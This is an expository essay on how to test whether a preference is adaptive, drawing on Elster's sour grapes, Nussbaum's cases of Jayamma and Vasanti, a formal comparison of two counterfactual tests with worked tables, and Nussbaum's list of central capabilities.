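# Choosing the alternatives and information used to test for adaptive preferences

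## What does the test ask, and what must be fixed before it can give an answer?

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by the limits on a person's options. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it, or come to prefer what they have. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, and much of the later debate has been about poverty, the position of women and the measurement of welfare. One way to tell suspect cases from harmless ones is to ask what the person would prefer if she had more options and knew more.

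### The fox and the brick carrier

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a fox close to starving sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable as his model of a process in which the fox, convinced that he will not get the grapes, comes to think badly of them without noticing the change. The fable fits this idea a little loosely. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fox makes a mistake, since the grapes are not sour. If he had merely stopped wanting them, he would not have been wrong about anything. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), keeps the name "sour grapes" for the change of belief and treats the loss of desire separately. The difference matters for any test that relies on information,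 because tasting the grapes would correct the fox's false belief, but a fox who had lost the desire might learn nothing from it.

The human case comes from *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to a book by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in the south Indian state of Kerala, for about forty-five years. She stacked twenty bricks at a time on a plank on her head, walked quickly to the kiln and handed them over two by two without twisting her neck. She moved 500 to 700 bricks in an eight-hour day and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this job for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter work at up to twice the pay. Employers never considered women for those jobs and never let them learn the skills. Jayamma's husband spent his income on tobacco, drink and meals out,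 and left her to support the children.

Anyone testing a preference first has to establish that the person holds it. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives two slightly different accounts of Jayamma, who did not protest. In one, neither her pay nor the division of money at home struck her as wrong. She accepted them as how things were and wasted no energy on being upset. In the introduction, though, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma felt she had a bad deal and saw no way of changing it. Perhaps long habit had changed what she wanted. Or perhaps she wanted better pay as much as anyone would and had correctly concluded that asking for it was useless, in which case she may have had no adaptive preference about her wages. She would have stayed silent in either case, so her silence can't show which is true.

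### Why satisfied preferences can mislead

Many economists, and many utilitarian philosophers (who hold that actions and policies should produce as much welfare as possible), measure how well a person's life goes by how far she gets what she wants. This view is attractive because it respects the person, since no expert tells Jayamma what is good for her. Nussbaum calls the unqualified form of this view subjective welfarism. It treats all existing preferences equally and bases social choice on some way of adding them up.

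On such a measure, the fox becomes better off if someone gives him the grapes or if he stops wanting them. In the "Sour grapes" chapter of his book, Elster asked utilitarians why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when the wants themselves may come from a process that "preempts the choice". He observed that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks they are sour because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. In an earlier version of the chapter, subtitled "utilitarianism and the genesis of wants", Elster said that every variety of utilitarianism faces this problem, whether its adherents judge single acts or general rules, and whether they count average or total welfare. That seems right, because the problem arises when the wants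 are formed, before anyone adds up how well they are satisfied.

Holton's preface distinguishes two complaints. The first is that if people adapted completely to whatever happened to them, every policy would satisfy them, and a government trying to satisfy preferences would have no reason to choose one policy over another. The second appeals to intuition: the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. A determined welfarist can resist this intuition by saying that the fox is spared something when he stops wanting the grapes. She can draw on Breakey's point that wanting what one cannot get brings disappointment, anxiety and wasted effort, so it can be wise to let such a desire go. Nussbaum concedes part of this, since children who wish to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off. If adaptation is often harmless or even sensible,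 being adaptive is not enough to disqualify a preference, and some further criterion must identify which adaptive preferences to disqualify.

The economist Amartya Sen came to the problem by studying deprivation. Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his 1985 remark that considerations of feasibility affect "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is undernourished, ill and without shelter can therefore score high on a scale of happiness or satisfied desire if she has learned to want little.

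A survey that Sen used, and that Nussbaum retells, suggests how large the effect can be. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta about their health, including many widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows as a group tended to be worse off in nutrition and health. These answers are judgements about health rather than preferences, so they are more like the fox's belief about the grapes than a lost desire. Nussbaum also allows that people used to being looked after may complain more once they lose the person who looked after them. On either explanation, sending doctors to the group that complained most would favour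 the widowers.

Sen responded by focusing on capabilities instead of satisfaction. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being healthy or taking part in politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* traces the concept to his 1979 lectures *Equality of What?*.

### Changing one's desires on purpose

Some people fit their desires to the world deliberately. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide that she would live better if she wanted less, and train herself to do so. Elster calls this character planning and distinguishes it from adaptive preference, because the person chooses the change, whereas the fox's desires change without his awareness. Many ordinary cases fall between the two, such as Breakey's examples of people who tell themselves to grow up or who burn their old photographs. They try to change what they want, but less systematically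 than the Stoic does. Some philosophers would apply a purely procedural criterion, judging a preference only by how it came about and not by what it is a preference for.

### The counterfactual test

In the counterfactual test, the tester asks whether a person would still hold a preference if she had other options or knew more. This does not require a full history. If she would still hold it, the preference does not seem to depend on her narrow circumstances. Otherwise, it does depend on them, and a policy maker has some reason to hesitate before relying on it.

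Versions of this question appear in quite different theories. According to Robeyns, the philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if, among other things, we do not think the person would have formed it under conditions favourable to her basic flourishing. (The test as stated here concerns whether a person would keep a preference, not whether she would have formed it.) According to Nussbaum, the economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

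However, the tester has to specify what "other options" and "knew more" mean. A person's feasible set is the options she actually has. The reference set is the options the tester supposes her to have. The informational baseline is what the tester supposes her to know or to have experienced. Until someone has fixed both the reference set and the informational baseline, the question has no definite meaning, and the person's preference can neither pass nor fail the test.

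Sensible people can easily choose different alternatives for the test, as an invented case shows. A retired man lives in a village, and the last bus home leaves the nearby town before dinner. He says that he likes to spend his evenings at home. His two daughters wonder whether he likes this only because he has adapted to the bus timetable. The elder imagines a bus that runs late into the night. She concludes that he would still stay in, because he would have a cold wait at the stop and has lost touch with the people he knew in town. The younger imagines him living in a flat in the town, near the cinema and his old colleagues. She is sure that he would then go out most evenings.

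Both daughters have chosen reasonable alternatives. A late bus is the smallest change that removes the obvious obstacle, which suits a tester who wants to stay close to the father's actual life. The flat removes the other things that keep him at home, the journey and the lack of company, and a tester who suspects that those matter more has good reason to use it. The daughters may agree about everything he would do in each situation. The elder calls his preference genuine and the younger calls it adaptive because they are using different reference sets, so no further fact about how he would behave will settle their disagreement.

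Information raises the same difficulty. Suppose the daughters agree on the late bus as the alternative. The elder asks what he would choose if he had read the timetable and the cinema programme. The younger asks what he would choose if he had spent a winter going out with his old colleagues and knew what such evenings were like. He might well turn down the late bus after reading the programme but take it after the winter. The younger daughter can object that a printed programme tells him almost nothing about what he is turning down. The elder can object that a winter of company also gives him new friends and habits, so by spring he may no longer be the man whose preference was in doubt.

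Jayamma's case has the same structure, with more at stake. When she could no longer carry bricks, she went without paid work and refused to become a domestic servant. Her community thought such work degrading, and she added that a servant is allied with an enemy class. If a tester had included domestic service in the reference set during her years at the kiln, she would probably have chosen to keep carrying bricks, and the tester might have concluded that this was her settled preference. If the tester had included kiln loading, which was lighter work for higher pay, the tester would expect her to take it. If the tester had imagined that she went to school as a girl, it would be hard to say what she would have wanted at all.

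Because of difficulties like these, Nussbaum thinks that in practice some relatively independent normative theory would have to guide the "murky exercise" of imagining all the relevant counterfactuals. Her own theory is a list of central capabilities. The village case supports the weaker part of her claim, since the father's present preferences do not determine whether the late bus or the flat is a relevant alternative, and something else must. The case does not show that this has to be a theory of what is good for people. A tester might instead pick the nearest alternative, or the ones that the person herself would take seriously, and would then have to justify that rule.

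### Who needs the test

Theorists of welfare and justice need such a test because they have to decide which preferences may count as reasons for a policy or a principle. Nussbaum is concerned with the most demanding use, choosing principles that a state could write into its constitution. Part of the difficulty there is circularity. She reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that laws and institutions help to create people's preferences, so a legislator cannot justify the laws simply by appealing to those preferences. A constitution based on the wishes of women in Jayamma's position might secure for them exactly what they had resigned themselves to.

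Development workers face the problem on a smaller scale when people turn down something an outsider thinks they need. Robeyns relays Khader's warnings about mistakes that are easy to make. An outsider may mistake a constraint in the person's surroundings for a fact about her psychology, which is the risk with Jayamma if she did feel that she had a bad deal. The outsider may also overlook a trade-off. The kiln offered steadier employment than construction or farm work, and Jayamma could take her children there, so a woman with no illusions about the pay might still have chosen it. Or the outsider may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar class or culture. Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, noted how widely the idea that poor people suppress their hopes had spread in development ethics, but, as Robeyns quotes him, he found that the available evidence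 "only provides limited support" for it. Diagnosing adaptive preferences too readily gives outsiders an excuse to ignore what poor people tell them.

Designers of value learners have come to the same question more recently. A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want or value from their behaviour or statements. Data on Jayamma's behaviour at the kiln would show decades of regular attendance and no request for promotion. For the system to tell whether she preferred carrying bricks or had no better option, its designers would have to build in some assumption about what else she could have done and what she knew about those alternatives.

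## How does the verdict change with the alternatives supplied?

The two daughters in the village reached different verdicts because one imagined a late bus and the other a flat in town. A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, a longer list of alternatives always makes the test harder. The effect of a longer list depends on what the tester asks, because the counterfactual test has two versions that can give opposite verdicts on the same person.

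### The choice version and the ranking version

Suppose a person picks option h from her feasible set F. A tester supplies a reference set R, which contains everything in F and usually something more, and an informational baseline I. The notation x ≻ y means that she strictly prefers x to y, and x ≽ y means that she likes x at least as much as y. Because her preferences may change with her options and information, ≻₀ denotes her actual ranking, and ≻₁ denotes the ranking she would have if she could choose anything in R and knew everything in I.

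In the choice version, the tester asks whether she would still choose h:

> h passes if h ≽₁ y for every option y in R. Otherwise h fails.

In the ranking version, the tester asks whether her ranking of h against a missing option would reverse once that option became available:

> h fails if R contains an option y from outside F such that h ≻₀ y and y ≻₁ h. Otherwise h passes.

The choice version uses only the hypothetical ranking. The ranking version also uses the person's current ranking, so the tester has to find out what she now thinks of things she cannot have.

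Anyone who fails the ranking version also fails the choice version, since she would not choose h if R contained something she liked better. But someone can fail the choice version and pass the ranking version if she already liked the missing option better than h and took h because it was the best she could get. She would switch if the missing option became available, but her ranking would stay the same.

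### People who make the best of poor options

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that most of the women in the literature on adaptive preferences are in this position. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she gives what she takes to be the ranking of Jayamma, the brick carrier: a better job without frustration, then her present job without frustration, then her present job with frustration. The lives of other women like her gave Jayamma good reason to think she would never get the better job, but Baber says she would gladly have taken it if offered. A tester who includes the better job, kiln loading, in the reference set would therefore find that Jayamma's preference for carrying bricks fails the choice version, although on Baber's account she never adapted.

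Vasanti, another woman whose life Nussbaum describes, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In Baber's reconstruction, she ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and homelessness without beatings last. She believed she would end up on the street if she left, but her parents' family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left. Her beliefs about her options changed, but nothing in the story suggests that she ever preferred being beaten.

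Baber contrasts these women with the hostages in a Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, whose preferences she thinks really did change. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. In 2009 she said that a person's values change in some way in such a situation. Unlike the women in Nussbaum's book, the hostages did not readily take the chance of something better. If Baber is right about all these cases, the choice version wrongly classes Jayamma's and Vasanti's preferences as adaptive and misses the adaptation in the hostages. The evidence about the hostages is less clear than Baber suggests, because someone in a vault might reasonably fear a police assault more than the robbers. Ehnmark's later remark about values is better support for a real change.

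Part of Baber's argument depends on defining a preference as a disposition to choose, given all the relevant information. By this definition the fox preferred the grapes all along, since he would have eaten them if he could have reached them, and he was merely mistaken about his own preference. But a preference defined this way can hardly ever fade while an option is out of reach and return when the option becomes available again. The rankings ≻₀ and ≻₁ could not differ because of availability alone, and the ranking version would have nothing to detect. Anyone who uses the ranking version must therefore mean something else by a person's present ranking, such as what she says when someone describes the missing option to her.

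Baber criticizes Nussbaum for speculating about what Jayamma was thinking, but she also speculates when she says that malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh would never have said that they disliked clean water. Her main point does not depend on this guess. Someone who would take a better option may have wanted it all along, and a tester who asks only what she would choose cannot tell whether she did.

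### Why a longer list is a harder test

Suppose that the person's ranking of the options in the reference set stays fixed, whatever else the tester adds. Her choices then satisfy contraction consistency, which Sen called property α. If she would choose an option from a set, she would also choose it from any subset that contains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, anyone who always picks the best option satisfies this condition, provided that her ranking is complete and acyclical. This means that she can compare any two options and that her preferences don't form a loop, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea.

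The consequence for the choice version takes a few lines to prove. Let R′ contain everything in R and at least one more option.

1. Suppose h fails with R. Then R contains some option y with y ≻₁ h.
2. R′ contains everything in R, so it contains y as well.
3. Her ranking is fixed, so she still prefers y to h, and h fails with R′.

Adding options can therefore turn a pass into a failure, but it can never turn a failure into a pass.

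At one extreme, the tester adds no options and no information, so R is the same as F. The person has already chosen h from this set, so h passes. Everyone else's choice also passes, however wretched the options, as long as they chose what they liked best. At the other extreme, the tester includes every conceivable option. Baber observes that preference rankings have no top unless we restrict them to a finite menu, because however good things are, they could be better. This suggests that almost nothing passes, though there may be a few contented people who would turn down every improvement.

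Between these extremes, h fails once the tester adds an option that the person likes better. A tester can therefore get the verdict they want by choosing when to stop adding options. Adding information is different because a new fact can make any option look better or worse, and so can change the verdict in either direction.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a woman can do unpaid work at home (h) or field labour (f), and she chooses to work at home. The tester is considering three further options: a job in the nearby town (c), the same job with childcare and safe transport (k), and an annuity that would give her a comfortable income for life (a). The table shows how she rates each option out of ten.

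| Option | While out of reach | If available | If available and she knows the long-run pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: unpaid work at home | already available | 6 | 6 |
| f: field labour | already available | 4 | 4 |
| c: town job | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| k: town job with childcare and transport | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| a: large annuity | 10 | 10 | 10 |

She thinks less of the two jobs while she cannot have them, but she never thinks less of the annuity. For simplicity, we assume that her rating of an option depends only on whether it is available and whether she knows the pay. The verdicts on her preference for working at home are then as follows.

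| Reference set | Does she know the pay? | She would choose | Choice version | Ranking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {h, f, c} | No | h | Pass | Pass |
| {h, f, c} | Yes | c | Fail | Fail: h and c reverse |
| {h, f, c, k} | No | k | Fail | Fail: h and k reverse |
| {h, f, c, k} | Yes | k | Fail | Fail: h reverses with c and with k |
| {h, f, c, k, a} | No | a | Fail | Fail: h and k reverse |
| {h, f, c, k, a} | Yes | a | Fail | Fail: h reverses with c and with k |

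With only the plain town job added and no news about pay, she passes both versions. Her rating of the job rises from 3 to 5 when it becomes available, but stays below the 6 she gives working at home. When the tester adds the job with childcare and transport, she fails both versions. She used to rate that job 5, below working at home, and now rates it 8.

The failure of {h, f, c} once she knows the pay is harder to interpret. Her rating of the town job rises from 3 to 7 when the job is available and she knows what it pays. Availability alone brings the rating to 5. If news of the pay adds two points whether or not she can have the job, the news alone also brings it to 5. Neither change would then be enough by itself to make her prefer the job to working at home, but together they are. The tester could call her original preference either adaptive or ill-informed, and the ratings give no reason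 to choose one description over the other. To separate the two effects, the tester would have to tell her the pay while the job was still out of reach and ask her to rate it again.

Now suppose that someone gives her the job with childcare and transport (k), and she takes it. Her feasible set is now {h, f, c, k}. If the tester adds the annuity to the reference set, she would choose the annuity, so k fails the choice version. The improvement that a reformer might have worked for then also counts as "adaptive". But k passes the ranking version, because she rated the annuity at 10 when she could not have it and would still do so if she could. Under that version, adding the annuity doesn't change the verdict on working at home either.

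The annuity is an extreme option, but it shows a general weakness of the choice version. A person fails that test whenever the reference set contains something she would like better, whether or not her circumstances have affected her preferences. The ranking version avoids this weakness because options she wanted all along do not count against her. With fixed ratings like these, adding options can still turn a pass into a failure, but never the reverse. Someone whose rankings do not change with availability, however, passes no matter how long the list is.

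### What counts as a separate option

The example treats the town job with and without childcare and transport as two options, but the tester could have listed only "a job in town". If the tester assumes this job comes without childcare or transport, the woman passes when she does not know the pay. If the tester assumes it comes with both, she fails.

Each description has something in its favor. Childcare and a bus are not part of the work, so a tester might think that including them changes the subject from jobs to public services. But if a mother can take the town job only by leaving her children alone and walking home in the dark, the option already includes more than the work, and calling it "the town job" hides this. Vasanti's choice has the same difficulty. "Leaving her husband" could mean leaving for the street or for her parents' house, and she ranked these very differently.

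The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses pets to show how a stated preference can be ambiguous. Preferring a dog to a cat may mean preferring a dog alone to a cat alone. For someone who already has a cat, it may mean preferring both animals to the cat alone. To avoid this ambiguity, theorists usually require the alternatives to be mutually exclusive. But this requirement does not settle how finely to divide them, so the tester still has to decide whether to include childcare in the description of a job. The proof about longer lists does not help, because it covers adding k to a list that still contains c, not replacing c with k.

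### When an extra option turns a failure into a pass

In the proof, the person had to keep preferring y to h when new options were added. Real people do not always do this. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) illustrates a choice that seems irrational with a man who takes apple pie when offered pie or brownies, but takes the brownies on hearing that he could also have crème caramel. If we test whether brownies are his preferred dessert, they fail with the two-dessert menu and pass with the longer one. This could not happen if his ranking of the desserts were fixed.

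The decoy effect has the same structure. People may become more likely to pick an option when the menu also includes one that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. In the worked example, the woman would choose the town job from {h, f, c} if she knew the pay, so working at home fails. Suppose the tester adds unpaid work in a relative's house, which is like working at home but with someone else giving the orders. She would never choose it, but if the comparison made her own home look attractive enough that she chose to work there instead of in town, working at home would pass.

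Some choices of this kind are sensible. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the fruit basket, but leaves it out of politeness when there is only one. His choices violate contraction consistency. An extra option can also give the chooser information. If the tester adds a second job at the same firm, guarding the workers' hostel against break-ins, the woman may infer that the neighbourhood is dangerous and turn down the town job she would otherwise have taken.

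Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can decide whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. On this view, a tester can't tell the polite guest from the customer swayed by a decoy just by looking at what they choose. Pattanaik and Xu (2009) developed a general framework for rational choice theory to accommodate criticisms of this kind, including that people's criteria may depend on the menu.

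People may also fail to notice what they prefer. Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" describes choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, showed that weakening contraction consistency in his theory is equivalent to dropping the assumption that people fully perceive their preferences among the available options. This matters for long reference sets because someone who would switch to a better job from a list of three might overlook it on a list of forty, keep what she has, and pass the test because the list was long.

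New options may also change how much the person values what she already has. The woman in the example gives working at home a 6 whatever else is available. But she might value it more if she had turned down a good job to do it, because she would then have chosen it. Suppose her rating for working at home rose to 9.5 once she could have the job with childcare and transport. If she knew the pay, she would take the town job from {h, f, c}, but stay at home when offered {h, f, c, k}. Her preference for home has grown stronger because she is freer to leave, not because she is confused. Her preference therefore fails the test with the first set of options and passes with the second.

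A tester could avoid some of these effects by offering the missing options one at a time, each against h alone. This removes decoys, but it also removes anything she values about having several real alternatives together. The tester would therefore need a reason to think that a choice between two options represents her better than a choice among many.

### Elster's two criteria

Elster approached these problems by asking when a want is autonomous, meaning roughly that it is the person's own and that her circumstances did not shape it in some disreputable way. He admitted that he could not define autonomy. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster treats it as "a mere residual", the property of whatever desires remain after we remove those produced by known bad mechanisms. Elster offered two criteria that can serve as indirect evidence of autonomy. They appear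 on pages 130 and 131 of *Sour grapes* and in the earlier version of the chapter in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*.

We can call one of them the beyond-reach criterion. If a person's options had shaped her wants, we would expect her to want only what she can have. So if the option she thinks best overall is outside her feasible set, we can presume that her wants are autonomous. If the option she wants most is in that set, there is more reason to suspect that her options shaped her wants, especially when the set is small.

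The beyond-reach criterion works in almost the opposite way to the choice version, where a better option outside the feasible set counts against the person. In the worked example, the woman's present ratings put working at home at the top of {h, f, c, k}, so by the beyond-reach criterion her preference is suspect. If the tester adds the annuity, her favourite option is out of reach, and the tester presumes she is autonomous. Most people would like a large annuity, so a tester who includes one will presume that most people are autonomous. Elster's wording gives some protection against this, since he speaks of probabilities and of how far a person's wants go beyond her options. A wish for free money is also weak evidence of whether someone has resigned herself to having no job. But if we therefore compare jobs only with other jobs, we are again choosing the reference set.

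Elster's no-reversal criterion applies to people whose favourite option is within reach but who may have come to prefer it through character planning, as a Stoic does. No strict preference should reverse between the rankings a person would have with two different feasible sets. A preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference. For instance, the fox may turn away from the grapes, but he should not also swap his ranking of raspberries and strawberries.

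His harshest example is a man who, while free, ranks being a free civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second, and being a guard there last. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. A true Stoic might instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment but still rank both above being a guard.

The no-reversal criterion is stricter than the ranking version because it covers every pair of options, not just those that include the person's choice. In the worked example, the woman rates field labour at 4 and the town job at 3 while the job is out of reach, but rates the job at 5 once it is available. So with {h, f, c} and no news about pay, she reverses her ranking of field labour and the town job and breaks Elster's condition, although she passes both versions of the test for working at home.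 This reversal is good evidence that her circumstances have affected her judgement, but a planner who only wants to know whether she would take the town job can ignore it.

We cannot tell from a reversal alone which of the two rankings to trust. Elster describes a farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer the mechanised kinds of farming that he used to rank lowest. He may have adapted to village life and later lost that adaptation, or he may have adapted to the city. Elster treats the case as readaptation, but the reversal fits either explanation.

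### Mongin's objections

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objected that the two criteria can conflict, and do so in Elster's central example, the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Elster imagines three states of society: x, before industry arrives; y, after it arrives; and z, in which people enjoy more of its benefits or more people enjoy them. Before industrialisation, people prefer x to both y and z. Afterwards, they prefer z to y and y to x. Elster adds that people, having got new things and then wanted more, are less satisfied in y by their new standards than they were in x by their old ones.

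A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to conclude that Britain should have stayed as it was. Elster found this unacceptable because he thought that people had gained autonomy, and that such a gain must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. His evidence for the gain is that people in y meet the beyond-reach criterion, since they want z, which they do not have. But they also violate the no-reversal criterion, because they used to strictly prefer x to y and now strictly prefer y to x.

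Elster could reply that he proposed the no-reversal criterion only tentatively and expected it to have few uses, because people seldom plan their characters. He might also say that each criterion is separate evidence and nobody has to satisfy both. This would weaken Mongin's objection, but Elster stated no-reversal as a condition on any two feasible sets, and the conflict also arises outside industrial Britain. Suppose the fox strictly prefers to go without the grapes while they are out of reach, and strictly prefers to eat them once he can reach them. He has recovered from sour grapes but has also reversed a strict preference. A rule against such reversals is therefore not enough by itself to distinguish recovery from a fresh adaptation.

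Mongin also thought that Elster should have distinguished more carefully between preferences that depend on a person's options and those that depend on the state she is in. A man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris, has the same options in both cities. Elster regarded the distinction as only conceptual. In practice it affects how to run the test, because offering the woman a town job changes her options, whereas putting her to work in town for a year also changes her daily life. Formal work on changing preferences has not settled such questions. According to *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, logicians' existing theories did not account well for adaptive preferences.

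Mongin's other main objection is that Elster relies on people ranking options they may not be able to imagine. A shopper can rank baskets of goods that she cannot afford, because she knows what the goods are. But Elster can say that people before industrialisation preferred x to y and z only if they had some idea of a society that did not yet exist, which Mongin calls a "premonition of the society to come". Mongin allows that people living in y may be able to evaluate z, but complains that Elster gives no general guidance about which merely possible options people can rank. A conventional utilitarian needs far less information, because he compares only how people rated their lives before and after industrialisation.

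The worked example has the same problem. It gives the job with childcare and transport a rating of 5 while that job is out of reach. But if no employer in the district has ever offered such a job, and the idea has never occurred to her, she has no present ranking of it against working at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such preferences incomplete and distinguishes several kinds. In some cases, she would reach one ranking through reflection or better information, and a patient interviewer might find it. In others, several rankings are equally open to her, and her answer could depend on how the interviewer describes the job.

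If she has no present ranking, there is no ranking to reverse, so she passes the ranking version even if she would gladly take the job. The choice version does not need her present ranking, but if she still cannot compare the two options after someone has explained them, the verdict depends on the rule for passing. Working at home fails if she must like it at least as much as every other option, but passes if she only has to prefer no other option to it. Under either rule, as long as her preferences stay fixed, adding options can turn passes into failures but not failures into passes, so contraction consistency gives the tester no reason to choose one rule over the other.

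## Can a list of basic goods supply the alternatives?

A list of basic goods could spare the tester from having to decide when to stop adding options. The best-known candidate is Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with other species and the natural world; play; and control over one's environment. The last includes taking part in politics, as well as owning property and looking for work on equal terms with others. Nussbaum thinks every government should secure all ten for each citizen, up to some threshold. She presents them as things that have value in any life a citizen might choose, but not as a complete account of a good life.

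### The list as a reference set

Nussbaum uses the list to separate harmful adaptation from harmless adaptation, which she thinks Elster's account cannot do. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, a hope that most people drop when they see that they cannot fulfil it. People living under feudalism did not aspire to political equality. Elster's description of the process fits both cases. Nussbaum distinguishes them by arguing that people have a right to political equality but not to a career in opera. A tester who follows her would include the vote in the reference set, but not a career in opera.

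The tester has to suppose that a person has more than legal permission to choose an alternative. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, explains Nussbaum's distinctions with the example of reading. Nearly every child is born with the potential to learn to read. A child who has learned has what Nussbaum calls an internal capability, but she can actually read only if she also has books and some time. Nussbaum's list requires the "combined" capability, which includes both the skill and the conditions for using it. A tester who supposes that a woman has all ten capabilities must therefore also suppose that she has had some schooling, so the list fixes part of the informational baseline as well as the reference set.

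For Jayamma, the brick carrier, the reference set would include moulding bricks and loading the kiln, with the training and pay that men received, as well as an education and the chance to own property in her name. It need not include a large annuity. Domestic service, which she refused, could be included or left out, because no heading on the list depends on it.

Jayamma accepted a rule that kept women out of the better jobs, and a household in which her husband spent his wages on himself. Both attitudes conflict with the list, but carrying bricks does not, unless the work ruined her health. Nussbaum believes that Jayamma came to hold these attitudes while she lacked opportunities on the list, so neither should influence a country's basic principles. If her employers had trained her and offered her the moulding job, and she had gone on carrying bricks, Nussbaum would have no reason to discount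 that choice. Nussbaum does not think that Jayamma had adapted in every respect, and calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

A practical advantage of the list is that a government using it would not need to find out whether Jayamma accepted her wages or silently resented them, which is hard to tell. It would owe her equal access to the moulding job in either case.

Nussbaum also states a stronger rule that involves no counterfactual. A habitual preference not to have an item on the list does not count in social choice, but an equally habitual preference for the item does. Under this rule, nobody has to work out what Jayamma would choose with more options, because the content of her preference determines whether it counts. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) quotes Nussbaum on videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association in India made to encourage women to see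 what else they could do. Nussbaum says we would not call the result progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. A girl who grows up expecting to vote may have examined her preference no more than a girl who grows up expecting not to. To treat the two preferences differently, Nussbaum needs independent grounds for thinking that the vote is worth having.

### Why people might agree on the list

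She argues partly from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and partly from the claim that people with very different beliefs can accept the list. The second argument draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's notion of an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for reasons that fit their own outlook. A Catholic and an atheist could agree that everyone should be able to get medical care without agreeing on why human life matters.

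Nussbaum finds support for this in what people want after they have gained a capability. Near Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Afterwards they asked the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and began to protect their food from flies. Asked about the biggest change in their lives, they answered together that they were cleaner now. Nussbaum contrasts such changes with Elster's examples of people who adapt to the city and can later readapt to the country. Women who have learned to read do not want to unlearn it, so she thinks they have discovered something about reading rather than merely got used to it.

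One-way changes in preference are weaker evidence than she suggests. People who are used to a large house rarely want a smaller one, yet a large house is not a basic good. A man whose wife has always waited on him may be just as unwilling to start cooking. The example of the women in Andhra Pradesh is stronger because clean water prevents disease, but that is a reason to value clean water whether or not anyone would give it up.

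Some women do return to traditional lives. Nussbaum replies that they have changed how they use their opportunities but do not want to abolish them. She describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted that she had stopped wearing the veil. When a political lobby asked Khala to support compulsory veiling for all women in Pakistan, she vehemently opposed it.

This distinction between having an opportunity and using it is also Nussbaum's main defence against the charge of paternalism. Her list requires a government to make food, schooling and the vote available, but nobody has to eat, study or vote. A person who fasts for religious reasons still has the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum admits that she consults only desires formed under decent conditions when she justifies the list, but she thinks this is consistent with leaving people free to choose. A state can oblige everyone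 to respect freedom of conscience and still leave people free to hold foolish religious beliefs. In the same way, it can ignore bad preferences when deciding which opportunities to protect and still let people use those opportunities badly.

Nussbaum has changed her list in response to what people told her. Early versions gave little prominence to property, which she associated with libertarian attacks on redistribution. She changed her mind after meeting women in India who cared intensely about owning land in their own names. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on adding an item on animals and nature, because they thought that no life without it could be truly human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and considered the item a romantic indulgence while people were suffering. Nussbaum concedes that there is no consensus on it and that people seem able to get used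 to living with or without nature. She keeps the item with less confidence, so a tester would have trouble saying whether a contented city dweller who never sees a tree has adapted or merely has different tastes.

The nature item is awkward for Nussbaum, but it helps her answer one of Begon's objections, that her account is viciously circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to work out the list together, but on Nussbaum's account their preferences are reliable only if they already value what is on it. Begon mentions asexual people who consider sexual satisfaction unimportant and think their lives go well without the opportunity for it. Nussbaum can either drop the item or discount the dissenters, and if she always discounts them, agreement is guaranteed. She has not always done so, since disagreement about nature reduced her confidence. Her description of a fair discussion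 also refers to freedom from fear, ignorance and desperate want, and someone with all these freedoms can still reject an item. However, she admits that these conditions resemble the list, and her rule about habitual preferences allows her to ignore many people before the discussion starts.

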